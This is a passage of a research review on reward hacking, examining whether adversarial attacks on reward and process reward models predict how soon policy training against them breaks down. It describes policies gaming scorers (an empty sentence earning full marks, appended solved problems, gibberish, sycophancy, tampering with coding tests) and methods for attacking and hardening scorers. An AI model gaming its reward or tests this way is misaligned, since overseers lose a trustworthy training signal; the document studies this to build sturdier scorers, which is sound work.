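Tiwari and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test so far, using process reward models, which grade a solution one step at a time. The model that best resisted their attack broke faster in training than one that the attack fooled easily. The attack could only add text to a flawed solution, while the policy in training could discard the solution altogether, and this difference probably explains most of the reversal.

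### Turning step scores into one score

A process reward model reads a solution from the beginning and scores each step, usually between 0 and 1. Attacks and training usually need a single number, so developers have to choose how to combine the step scores. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines three common methods, which take the lowest, last or average step score. If the four steps of a solution score 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.60, these methods give 0.20, 0.60 and 0.66 respectively.

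Step scores also mean different things in different models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that score whether a step is correct from models that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that point. Tiwari and colleagues attacked both kinds. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (Qwen-7B) scores correctness, and its overall score is the minimum over steps. Two versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of success. A score of 0.6 from Qwen-7B therefore doesn't mean the same as 0.6 from a Skywork model.

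### Fixed edits

In the first test, Tiwari and colleagues made fixed edits to solutions, without any search, and recorded how the scores from Qwen-7B and Skywork-7B changed. Rewording a solution, making it longer or shorter, or reordering the text within a step changed the average score by at most 0.04. They then made edits that should lower the score a lot.

| Edit | Change in Qwen-7B's score | Change in Skywork-7B's score |
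|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unjustified assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pair the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Qwen-7B appears stricter about mismatched numbers and unsupported assumptions. The averages contradict a chart caption in the paper that describes it as missing such assumptions. It was much less sensitive to the question. Removing the question lowered its score by only 0.07, even though nobody can tell whether a solution answers a question they haven't seen. Qwen-7B's scores seem to depend mainly on whether the steps contain visible mistakes, and much less on whether they solve the problem.

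### Adding optimised tokens

The second test used gradients to find a string of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. At each position, the attack started with a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary. Over 1,000 iterations, it adjusted the weights to raise the score. A growing penalty for spreading the weight over many tokens pushed each position toward a single real token.

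Tiwari and colleagues fitted the string to eight solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, and tested it on eight solutions to the 2025 problems. These are the average scores on the 2025 solutions:

| Scorer | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
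| Skywork-7B | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The attack tripled Skywork-1.5B's score, though it needed many tokens to do so, and barely changed Skywork-7B's. A single optimised embedding, which doesn't have to match any real token, raised Skywork-1.5B's scores substantially, but the best single real token raised them only from 0.237 to 0.289 on the solutions used for fitting.

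The attack lowered Qwen-7B's scores. On the eight solutions used for fitting, a single added token cut the average from 0.658 to 0.355, a larger drop than 100 tokens caused. The attacker would have done better to add nothing, which suggests that the search worked badly as well as that the scorer was hard to fool. The sample was also small. The other group of eight solutions averaged only 0.287 before any attack, and given such a large difference between the groups, the second group's fall of 0.042 may mean very little.

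Qwen-7B looked more vulnerable on one other measurement. Tiwari and colleagues varied the optimised tokens slightly and calculated the volume under the resulting surface of scores, reasoning that an exploit is more practical if it survives small changes. With 100 tokens, the volume was 1.57 for Qwen-7B and 1.50 for Skywork-1.5B. Because Qwen-7B's string did not transfer, they interpret its larger volume as a sign of weaknesses specific to particular solutions.

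A different attack also had more success against Qwen-7B. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted redundant steps, such as restatements and repeated checks, that left the final answer unchanged. Qwen-7B's score rose by more than 10% on 47.6% of the solutions. This is an easier test to meet than making a bad answer outscore a good one, because it also counts rises on correct solutions. Still, restating a step can raise Qwen-7B's score, so it is hard to call the scorer resistant to added text in general.

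### Training against two of the scorers

For the third test, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on the 2024 AIME problems. They used group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. One run used rewards from Skywork-1.5B and another used rewards from Qwen-7B. The gold score was the share of problems with a correct final answer.

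In training against Skywork-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%, or about one of the 30 problems in a year's exam. In the run against Qwen-7B, the collapse described earlier, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy was 0%. The policy answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

An evaluator who saw only the token attack results would have chosen Qwen-7B as the safer scorer to train against. The results of the fixed edits would mostly have supported that choice, except for the small penalty for removing the question.

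### Why the order reversed

Appending text to a solution can't raise a minimum. The flawed step keeps its low score, and a new step can only leave the minimum where it is or lower it. In the earlier example, adding four steps that each score 0.95 lifts the average from 0.66 to 0.81 but leaves the minimum at 0.20. Shihab and colleagues give the general formula for an average. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average score of r′ changes the overall average by

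m/(k + m) × (r′ − r)

If a scorer averages step scores, padding a solution raises its overall score when the new steps score above the existing average. The analysis of redundant steps assumes such a scorer.

Qwen-7B reads from left to right, so text placed after the flawed step can't change that step's score. Tiwari and colleagues therefore put the attack string between the question and the solution for Qwen-7B, and at the end of the solution for the Skywork models. An early string helps only if it raises the flawed step's score without lowering any other step's. They suggest the attack on Qwen-7B failed because raising one step's score lowered others.

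Deleting text is much easier. Earlier scores don't depend on later steps, so cutting a solution short can never lower its minimum step score. In the example, stopping just before the flawed step raises the score from 0.20 to 0.90. This requires no gradients, but it is outside the search space of an attack that keeps the flawed solution and adds tokens to it.

The policy was free to try it, and taking the minimum step score encourages short answers because each extra step is another chance of a low score. If each step independently had a 90% chance of passing, a ten-step solution would pass 35% of the time and a one-step answer 90% of the time. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim is even more likely to pass. One harmless sentence would also have a high average score, so the minimum is only part of the explanation. Qwen-7B could not penalise a policy for failing to solve the problem,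 and the attack could not reveal this because it searched a different set of outputs.

### How much of the Skywork gain was style

The policy trained against Skywork-1.5B kept writing solutions, but they were elaborate and wrong. To find out what the scorer was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. They attribute this drop of 0.169, which is 43% of the 0.395 gained in training, to style.

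Rephrasing by itself probably explains little of that drop. In the fixed-edit test, it lowered Skywork-7B's scores by only 0.02 on average, although that test used the larger model and different solutions. Tiwari and colleagues call the remaining 57% the content component, but with accuracy near zero, better mathematics can't explain most of it. Some of it may come from choices that rephrasing leaves unchanged, such as which steps to include, which can also mislead a scorer.

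In this case the attack gave a useful warning. The connectors and formatting tokens in its strings for Skywork-1.5B suggested that the model over-rewarded text that looks like mathematics, and training exposed the same weakness. In their lay summary, Tiwari and colleagues call current graders fluency detectors. That description fits Skywork-1.5B better than Qwen-7B, which gave a perfect score to a sentence containing no reasoning at all.

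### What happens with stronger policies

Accuracy in these two runs began near zero, so it had too little room to fall for a turning point to be visible. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained stronger policies against their own 7-billion-parameter process reward model and did see a turning point. With a reward close to the lowest step score, a 7-billion-parameter policy raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3% at its best saved checkpoint. At step 270, correct answers in training dropped sharply while the proxy reward rose.

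When Cheng and colleagues added up the step scores instead, training collapsed at step 25. Both runs used the same scorer, so attacking its individual step scores would have given the same result for both, even though one run lasted more than ten times as many steps as the other before breaking down. An evaluator who wants to predict a turning point therefore has to attack the combined score that training will use.

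The near-minimum runs also ended with policies that wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the scorer's reading order. It grades each step before reading any later ones, so a pleasantry can get a high score even when it is the entire answer. The failure with Qwen-7B is therefore not specific to one small policy. Adding a reward based on correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised the best average accuracy to 53.3%.

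A simpler remedy is to give no reward to a response without a final answer. The sentence that broke Qwen-7B would then have scored zero. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) used this rule when training policies on medical multiple-choice questions. With the minimum over steps as the reward, accuracy on one set of questions rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the reward settled at about 0.73–0.75. With the average, the reward approached 1.0 and accuracy ended 0.9 points below its starting value. So the minimum held up better once the policy had to give an answer.

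The size of the policy also mattered. Fan and colleagues compared training with using the scorer to choose the best of 16 answers. A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 73.4% with training and 68.5% with best-of-16 selection, but a 1.7-billion-parameter policy did slightly worse with training, at 61.4% against 63.3%. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained was smaller still, and it faced problems it could almost never solve. It may never have had a realistic way to earn a high reward through good reasoning, which would make training more likely to push it towards any exploit.

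A stronger policy can still collapse quickly. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter policy trained without format constraints reached a reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while its accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems fell to near zero. The policy attempted the given problem and then appended a different, already solved problem, and the scorer gave the whole response full marks. The collapse was about as fast as in the Qwen-7B run, but here the policy raised its reward by adding text. With a reward model that judged only outcomes, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then suddenly collapsed.

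### What two training runs can settle

The Qwen-7B run shows that a scorer can withstand a gradient attack and still be useless as a training signal. The run is much weaker evidence that attack results generally misrank scorers, because with only two scorers, an attack with no predictive value would misrank them half the time.

The comparison also changed several things at once. Qwen-7B and Skywork-1.5B differ in size and in what their step scores mean, and Tiwari and colleagues combined the scores differently for each model and inserted the attack string in different places. Qwen-7B's resistance may come more from taking the minimum step score than from anything the model learned. The claim that it broke faster rests on how quickly the reward rose, because the final accuracies differ by about one problem. The researchers tracked reward and accuracy but not KL divergence, so we can't tell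 from their results which policy had moved further when its scorer failed.

Training the same policy against Skywork-7B would have been a fairer test, because Skywork-7B belongs to the same family as Skywork-1.5B and the token attack affected it far less. If it had lasted longer in training than Skywork-1.5B, the attack would have ranked two similar scorers correctly, and the reversal with Qwen-7B would look like a result of how its step scores were combined. The test would also need easier problems or a stronger policy, so that accuracy could rise before it fell.

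## Does a scorer hardened against attacks last longer in training?

A hardened scorer, meaning one trained to resist attacks, probably lasts longer in training, although only one experiment has measured how much longer. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that a hardened reward model kept its generator ahead of the original model for two to three times as many training steps as an unhardened one did. Tamber and colleagues found that hardened reward models produced slightly better generators, but they did not look for a turning point.

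These comparisons are better controlled than the one between Qwen-7B and Skywork-1.5B, because the hardened and unhardened scorers start from the same language model and share most of their training data. But hardening can also change a scorer's accuracy and how quickly a generator learns from it, so the improvement may not come from resistance to attack.

### How hardening works

In adversarial training, developers search for outputs that the scorer wrongly rates highly, then train it to mark them down. Tamber and colleagues do this by making an altered copy of each response in a training batch and adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

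w · max(0, s(altered) − s(original))²

Here, s is the score and w sets the strength of the hardening. If w is 0.5 and a few misspellings raise a response's score from 1 to 3, the penalty is 2. If the score stays the same or falls, there is no penalty. The method needs no new human labels, because it assumes only that damaging a response should not raise its score.

They made the altered copies with random typing errors, gradient-guided token swaps or inserted sentences on unrelated subjects. They also used a version of projected gradient descent, training the scorer to rank responses correctly after a small harmful change to their embeddings. Their combined hardening used all four methods. Each alteration in training took a single step, so the training attacks were much weaker than those later used against the scorer.

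Other developers train the attacker as well. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), one model learns to turn correct reasoning steps into convincing wrong ones, while the scorer learns to spot them. Developers use an opponent because a scorer trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to miss newer and subtler ones.

### How much hardening slowed the attacks

Tamber and colleagues attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model with and without hardening. They used 100 prompts, each with three rejected responses, and excluded any prompt on which one of the scorers already preferred a rejected response. Their search could try up to 131,072 candidates per response (512 steps of 256), the same budget described earlier.

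The table shows the effect of combined hardening at medium strength. An inserted sentence counts as a success if it raises a good response's score at all.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random typing errors | 93.3% | 62.7% | 97.9 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% | 93.8 | 272 |
| Language-model-guided swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% | 48.6 | 83.1 |
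| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

Hardening helped least against word swaps that a language model proposed to fit the context. The scorer had not trained on these swaps, and they still succeeded almost every time. Some of the altered responses may have partly deserved their higher scores, though. In one example, the rejected response explained how to build a program that generates racial slurs. The swaps turned its last steps into garbled warnings, including one that such content is illegal. The earlier steps were unchanged, so the response was still bad, but arguably a little better than before.

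Hardening against one attack can also make a scorer more vulnerable to another. The strongest hardening with projected gradient descent alone cut the success rate of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 91.3%, but inserted sentences then raised the score 4.01% of the time, up from 2.33%.

It is unclear whether the average step counts include failed attacks. Tamber and colleagues write that they record a failed attack as 512 steps, but according to a table caption, the averages cover only successful attacks. The numbers fit better if failures are included. Against one heavily hardened scorer, 30% of attacks succeeded and the average was 403 steps. If that average covered only successes, most of them would have had to come near the end of the search.

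Assuming that failed attacks count as 512 steps, successful gradient-guided attacks took about 73 steps on average before hardening and about 140 after, a twofold increase instead of the threefold one in the table. For language-model-guided swaps, the average rises from about 45 to 70. The published averages are the fairer comparison because they cover the same 300 responses for both scorers. Averaging only the successes leaves out the responses that were hardest to attack, and hardening creates more of those. Even the published averages probably understate the difference, since an attack that would have needed 5,000 steps counts as 512.

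A smaller budget would have made hardening look far more effective. Tamber and colleagues show this with a retriever, a scorer that rates how relevant a passage is to a search query. They attacked it with random typing errors, using either the full budget or one-sixteenth of it:

| Candidates scored per passage, at most | Success, unhardened | Success, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 72% | 9% |
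| 131,072 | almost 100% | 78% |

Hardening seems to prevent seven out of eight successful attacks with the smaller budget, but only about one in five with the larger one. The figures for a reward model might differ, but the pattern is not limited to retrievers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe reports that attack success on language models rises smoothly with the compute used for the attack, even after adversarial training. Hardening may therefore mostly delay successful attacks rather than prevent them.

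### Training against the hardened scorers

Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with 3 and 8 billion parameters against reward models of the same sizes, for about 640 steps. They compared an unhardened scorer with two scorers that had combined hardening, one medium-strength and one high-strength, and ran each with a KL penalty of 0.01 or 0.02. KL per token tended to be highest with the unhardened scorer and lowest with the strongly hardened one.

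Gemini 3 Flash, a language model from Google, judged quality by comparing the 8-billion-parameter chatbots' answers to 1,774 prompts on a scale from −2 to 2, where 1 means slightly better. Positive numbers in the table mean the generator named first did better.

| Comparison | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Unhardened scorer vs no training | +0.29 | +0.21 |
| Medium hardening vs no training | +0.34 | +0.32 |
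| High hardening vs no training | +0.34 | +0.32 |
| Medium hardening vs unhardened scorer | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| High hardening vs unhardened scorer | +0.07 | +0.10 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but the advantage of hardening is small. A score of +0.07 is equivalent to the judge slightly preferring the hardened scorer's generator on seven prompts in 100 and calling the rest ties. Medium and high hardening did not differ significantly.

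Tamber and colleagues interpret these results as consistent with less reward hacking. However, the generators trained against the unhardened scorer still outperformed the original model, so they did not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter threshold for reward hacking. They may not have reached their turning points either. A weaker penalty normally lets a generator move further, and with the unhardened scorer the weaker penalty gave the better result (+0.29 against +0.21). If the gold score rises to a single peak and then falls, the run with the stronger penalty must have ended before that peak.

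Yet hardening had its larger advantage, +0.10, with that stronger penalty. The run it was compared with had not begun to overoptimise, so delayed overoptimisation can't explain the advantage. More likely, hardening made each nat of movement more useful. This argument rests on a difference of 0.08 between two comparisons, which could be noise.

Whether that also means a later turning point depends on how hardening changes the constants a and b in Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d). If hardening only lowers b, as using a larger proxy did, the turning point comes later. If it raises a and b by the same proportion, the gold score is higher at every distance before the turning point, but the turning point stays at the same KL. Tamber and colleagues plotted the proxy reward and KL during training, but not the gold score, so their results don't show which of these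 happened.

They also attacked the 3-billion-parameter scorers but had the judge compare generators trained against the 8-billion-parameter ones, and they report no attacks on the scorer with high combined hardening. Resistance to attacks doesn't carry over reliably between sizes. When they attacked three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, another family of reward models, gradient-guided swaps succeeded on 68% of responses at 3 billion parameters and 88% at 8 billion.

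### Hardening against a trained attacker

Bukharin and colleagues write that the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness is to see how long training against it can run before reward hacking occurs. They propose an attack as another way to measure it, and their attacker is itself a generator trained by reinforcement learning.

The attacker's reward depends on two reward models, the target and a second one for comparison. For an answer y it is

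target(y) − λ · second(y), if target(y) is above a threshold

target(y) − C, otherwise

The threshold is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and C is a large constant penalty for scoring below it. The weight λ was 8, 10 or 12. With λ at 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21, while an answer that scores 1 on both earns −9. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low.

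Disagreement between scorers is a useful sign of low quality only when it is extreme. In a test with a larger reward model as the gold score, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers. The method also can't find a weakness that both scorers share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

They report success rates above 80% against leading reward models. When people judged 50 samples for each model, the rates were 100% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored one answer in a pair higher while the judge preferred the other. The attacker found a different trick for each reward model, including repeating the prompt, putting gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and leaving out punctuation.

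To harden a scorer, they paired each successful attack with a better-than-average ordinary answer to the same prompt and labelled the attack as rejected. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked the new model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Using more than about 1,000 pairs made the final generators worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another.

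Bukharin and colleagues then trained generators against 8-billion-parameter scorers in two settings. In the synthetic setting, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score, the unhardened scorer's generator peaked at 50 steps. Hardening raised the best gold score only a little, but the score held up much better afterwards. In the setting with human preference data, the unhardened run peaked at 80 steps. Three judge models, two language models and a reward model, assessed the generators' answers to 128 new prompts. The hardened scorer's generator improved on the original model for two to three times as many steps as the unhardened one's. (The introduction to the paper gives the figure as three times.)

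A model reaches the turning point before it falls behind the original model, but in Gao and colleagues' formula the distances at which these happen have a fixed ratio. If both runs followed the formula and moved away from the original model at a steady rate, the turning point also came two to three times later with the hardened scorer.

Ordinary training rarely produced failures as bad as the attacker's, so it is a little surprising that this kind of hardening helped. In the synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues overoptimised a generator by training it for 150 steps, three times as long as the best run. Only 1.3% of its attacks on new prompts passed their strict test, compared with 100% of the trained attacker's. The test requires an above-average proxy score and a gold score almost two standard deviations below average. Most of the generator's answers were good, with small quirks such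 as too much formatting.

One possible explanation is that severe and mild exploits share features. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, give some evidence for this. They trained one model to attack a frozen reward model and another to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal representations. The recogniser then lowered the reward for suspicious answers during RLHF. A recogniser trained in one domain helped to suppress exploits in others, and an attacker trained only to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic.

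### Other explanations for the improvement

A hardened scorer might do better in training simply because it is more accurate. Tamber and colleagues hardened an 8-billion-parameter scorer at medium strength, and its average accuracy on two preference tests was 67.8%, compared with 66.9% without hardening. The scorer that Bukharin and colleagues hardened improved from 83.3% to 84.0% accuracy on RewardBench.

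The strongly hardened scorer had an average accuracy of 67.1%, almost the same as the unhardened scorer's, and a slightly worse loss on held-out data, yet the judge still preferred its generators. Small differences in loss may not matter much. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares several reward models with 44 million parameters, and the one with the highest validation loss avoided overoptimisation while others with lower losses did not. But that result also means scorers that look nearly identical can behave differently in training. Tamber and colleagues report only one scorer at each strength, so some of the difference could be luck. Bukharin and colleagues repeated their synthetic runs with three random seeds.

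Hardening could also change the scale of the scores. With a fixed KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty, so a hardened scorer with compressed scores would keep the generator closer to the reference model. This probably doesn't explain Tamber and colleagues' results, because they rescaled each scorer's rewards before training and the learning signal in every batch, so multiplying all the scores by a constant would leave the updates unchanged. Bukharin and colleagues' training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt but doesn't divide by the spread, so scale would matter there unless they equalised it first.

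Slower learning is harder to rule out. Suppose hardening doesn't change the KL at which the gold score peaks, but makes the generator take twice as many steps to reach it. The scorer would then appear to last twice as long. Bukharin and colleagues measured endurance in steps, so some of their two- to threefold gain could come from this. But they also found a slightly higher peak in the synthetic setting, which slower learning alone would not produce. Plotting the gold score against KL for both scorers would show whether the hardened scorer's peak comes at a higher KL or only after more steps.

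Slower learning would not explain Tamber and colleagues' result. If the unhardened scorer's generators were still improving as they moved further, a generator that had moved less far should have been worse, but it was better. Their measure of distance leaves some doubt, because KL per token does not account for the length of the answers. To use invented numbers, a generator at 0.020 nats per token that writes 500 tokens has moved 10 nats per answer, while one at 0.015 that writes 800 tokens has moved 12. A lower KL per token could therefore go with a higher KL per answer, which is what Gao and colleagues' curves use.

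Finally, some of the benefit may not require attacks. Bukharin and colleagues also tested RRM, which adds responses from unrelated prompts to the training data. RRM was a strong competitor, although training with it was still less stable than with their own method. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, 2025) made reward models more robust by regularising their training, and generators trained with them matched the gold preferences better. A scorer can apparently become a better training signal without training on adversarial examples, so improvements after hardening don't show that resistance to a particular attack is the property that matters.

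### Can the size of the gain be predicted?

In both experiments, the hardened scorers gave better results in training. To predict a turning point, an evaluator would also need to know how much extra training a given amount of resistance allows, and that could depend heavily on the attack used to measure resistance. The same combined hardening made gradient-guided attacks take 2.9 times as many steps on average and language-model-guided attacks 1.7 times as many, and it cut the success rate of inserted sentences by a factor of almost 80. Tamber and colleagues have no turning points, so they can't test whether any of these numbers would predict one.

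Bukharin and colleagues measured how long their scorer lasted in training, but their attack result is a success rate that fell to almost zero. We can't tell from such a low rate whether training should last twice as long or 20 times as long. A curve of attack success at larger budgets might have shown how much more resistant the hardening had made the scorer.

Strong attacks also require substantial computation, which limits how much they save compared with training runs. Training Bukharin and colleagues' attacker took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, the same as training an ordinary generator. Two rounds of hardening raised the total from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Tamber and colleagues' gradient-guided attack on a single 3-billion-parameter scorer took about 24 hours on one GPU, while a training run took about 20 hours on four less powerful GPUs. Attacking first would mainly save gold scores.

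Tamber and colleagues have already done half of the experiment that could test whether attack results predict how long a scorer lasts in training. They attacked 17 versions of the same 3-billion-parameter reward model, hardened in different ways and to different degrees, and released their code and models. Someone could now train one generator against each version and record the gold score along the way. With runs as long as the original ones, this would take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours, not counting the gold scoring. The KL penalty would probably have to be weaker than theirs, or some runs might end before the gold score starts to fall.

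## Does it matter whether the attack finds outputs the generator could produce?

It probably matters a great deal, because an attack may predict what happens in training only if it searches outputs that training can reach from the reference policy. No experiment has tested this hypothesis directly, but it would explain why Qwen-7B resisted added tokens but then gave full marks to one empty sentence.

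An output is reachable if training can make it common through a series of changes that each raise the score. Surprisal, the nats of optimisation needed to make the generator always give an output, doesn't determine whether that output is reachable. Suppose an exploit needs two odd features, and each appears independently in one answer in 1,000. One answer in a million has both. With 512 answers per training step, the generator would produce the combination about once in 2,000 steps, but each feature alone about once every two steps. If either feature raises the score by itself, training makes it common and the combination soon follows. If each lowers the score unless the other is present, training makes both rarer and the generator may never learn the exploit, even though its surprisal is the same as in the first case.

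If the hypothesis is right, a successful attack is weak evidence about training when its outputs are unreachable, and a failed attack is reassuring only if the search covered the reachable outputs. Knowing which outputs are reachable would still not be enough to predict the turning point well, because it also depends on how much damage the exploits do and how fast they spread.

### Training a policy to write gibberish

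The unreadable strings that Zhang and colleagues found are a useful test case because they look nothing like a chatbot's normal answers. The attack used reinforcement learning, but with help that ordinary training lacks, so ordinary training may not find the same strings.

The attack policy was a standard chatbot model that initially wrote normal prose. A fixed table replaced each token in its answer with another. In the stronger version of the attack, the table was a random shuffle of the vocabulary, so a sentence about a dog might turn into scraps of computer code and Czech. The reward model then scored the scrambled text, and the training algorithm used that score to update the policy's choice of original tokens. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the resulting text included repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule". This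 text scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

In effect, training started from a policy that already wrote gibberish. A one-to-one shuffle leaves the KL divergence between the trained and untrained attack policies unchanged, but that divergence is the distance from a gibberish writer. An ordinary generator would first have to get from prose to gibberish, a step the table made without adding to the measured divergence.

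Before training, the scrambled answers scored −18.15 on average, even lower than random tokens. But nine of the 800 already scored higher than GPT-5's answers, and because answers to the same prompt differed in score, the algorithm could reinforce the higher-scoring ones. Random tokens failed because they had no such guidance.

The result doesn't depend on one particular shuffle, since it also held in a version where the attack policy was a Qwen model and the table mapped each of its token numbers to the token with the same number in the Llama reward model's vocabulary. These answers scored 33.64 on average, and 97.6% scored higher than GPT-5's. Against a Qwen-based reward model from the same family, the two versions succeeded 97.9% and 92.9% of the time.

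Zhang and colleagues also truncated the Qwen attack policy's answers at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the results. The shortest pieces had negative average scores, and even at 1,792 tokens the average was only about 7, well below GPT-5's 17.48. At the full 2,048 tokens it jumped to more than 30. A generator that produced a few hundred tokens of this text would therefore score worse than one that gave a good answer, so training would discourage the gibberish well before it became long enough to score well. However, the attack policy was rewarded only for complete answers, and a policy with a lower length limit might have found shorter exploits.

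Zhang and colleagues switched the KL penalty off, and they report no KL divergences and no run without the token table. A rough calculation suggests that training with the penalty would not lead a generator to the gibberish. The strongest gibberish scored 26.3 points more than GPT-5's answers on average. With a penalty of 0.05 points per nat, a generator that could already match GPT-5 would gain from switching to gibberish only if the switch added less than 526 nats of KL divergence, or 0.26 nats for each of 2,048 tokens. The attack string that Kwa and colleagues found added about 10 nats per token. Repetition lowers that figure, because a language model soon comes to expect a string it has already seen several times, but it would have to fall by a factor of almost 40.

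Without a KL penalty, the answer is less clear. The attack policy that Bukharin and colleagues trained had no token table, but it learned to put gibberish in the middle of long answers to fool one reward model. Training can therefore move a policy from normal prose to some kinds of gibberish, at least when the attacker's reward favours answers that a second scorer dislikes. A direct test would be to train the same chatbot against the same reward model without the table, at several KL penalties, and count how often it writes gibberish.

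### An attacker that starts where training starts

Beigi and colleagues designed their attack to stay much closer to ordinary training. Their attacker, called the Hacker, begins as a copy of the model from which RLHF will later start. The model that learns to recognise its exploits, called the Auditor, estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises

score + 0.5 · log A − 0.1 · KL

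An answer loses only 0.05 points if the Auditor rates it 90% likely to be genuine, but 2.3 points if the Auditor rates it 1% likely. The Hacker therefore looks for exploits that the Auditor misses, and the Auditor then trains on them. Beigi and colleagues included the KL penalty to keep the Hacker's language plausible, so that it could not win with degenerate text. This should rule out most exploits like the gibberish above.

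The study covers three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), excessive length, and gaming coding tests. The table compares a Hacker trained on all three with ordinary RLHF. The rates before training match those of Llama-2-7B, so the last row uses that model's results.

| Policy | Sycophancy | Gaming of coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.2% | 4.2% |
| Hacker | 68.9% | 59.7% |
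| Ordinary RLHF | 72.4% | 61.3% |
| Ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty | 57.6% | 47.9% |

The Hacker and ordinary RLHF ended up with very similar rates, but that doesn't prove they used the same exploits. A model can game a coding test by writing the expected outputs into its program or by tampering with the test itself, and the rate counts both. Beigi and colleagues don't compare the two policies' outputs directly. They also chose the three kinds of exploit in advance, so the rates would miss any other kind that only one policy learned.

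Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the Hacker's outputs and then used it for RLHF on Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy was 43.1%, compared with 67.6% under the original reward model, and test gaming was 32.3% instead of 56.9%. If the Hacker had found only exploits that RLHF never reaches, penalising them should have made little difference. However, the generator's helpfulness score was also lower, at 70.4 instead of 79.2, so the retrained reward model may have discouraged some good behaviour too.

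The Auditor did better, with sycophancy at 36.4% and test gaming at 18.4% when it lowered the reward for suspicious answers. Helpfulness was almost unchanged at 78.6. The Auditor had learned about exploits from the Hacker, so it could hardly have been this selective unless the Hacker's exploits had something in common with those of ordinary training. But they may share a general sign of exploitation in the reward model's internal representations rather than the same tricks.

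Beigi and colleagues also varied the Hacker's KL penalty, which bears more directly on reachability. Halving the penalty let the Hacker move further from the starting model, and the finished defence worked less well. Test gaming rose from 18.4% to 22.8% and sycophancy from 36.4% to 39.6%. Doubling the penalty made little difference. This is what one would expect if a Hacker that moves further away finds exploits that matter less in ordinary training. But other changes to the settings had effects of similar size, and Beigi and colleagues didn't try removing the penalty altogether.

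None of this shows that the Hacker can predict a turning point. In ordinary RLHF, true performance diverged from the proxy score earliest for test gaming and latest for sycophancy. Beigi and colleagues give no timings for the Hacker, so we can't tell whether it also learned to game tests first. The attack also probably saves little computation, because it is so similar to an ordinary training run.

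### Small pixel changes and whole new images

With image scorers, the gap between attack and training can be much wider. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes an attack on CLIP, a model often used to score how well an image matches a description. The attack could change each pixel by at most two brightness levels out of 255, which people would hardly notice. It raised the scores of bad images and lowered those of good ones. Afterwards, pure noise scored higher than images from Imagic, a capable image-editing model.

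An image generator has to change its weights, which affect every image it makes, so it can't adjust pixels one at a time. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes a training method that calculates the gradient of the score with respect to the image's pixels, g, as a gradient attack does, but then passes it back through the generator to its weights. On one aesthetic scorer, this was more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning.

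Let J be the matrix that describes how much each pixel changes when each weight changes. A small update of size η then changes the image by approximately

Δx ≈ η · J · Jᵀ · g

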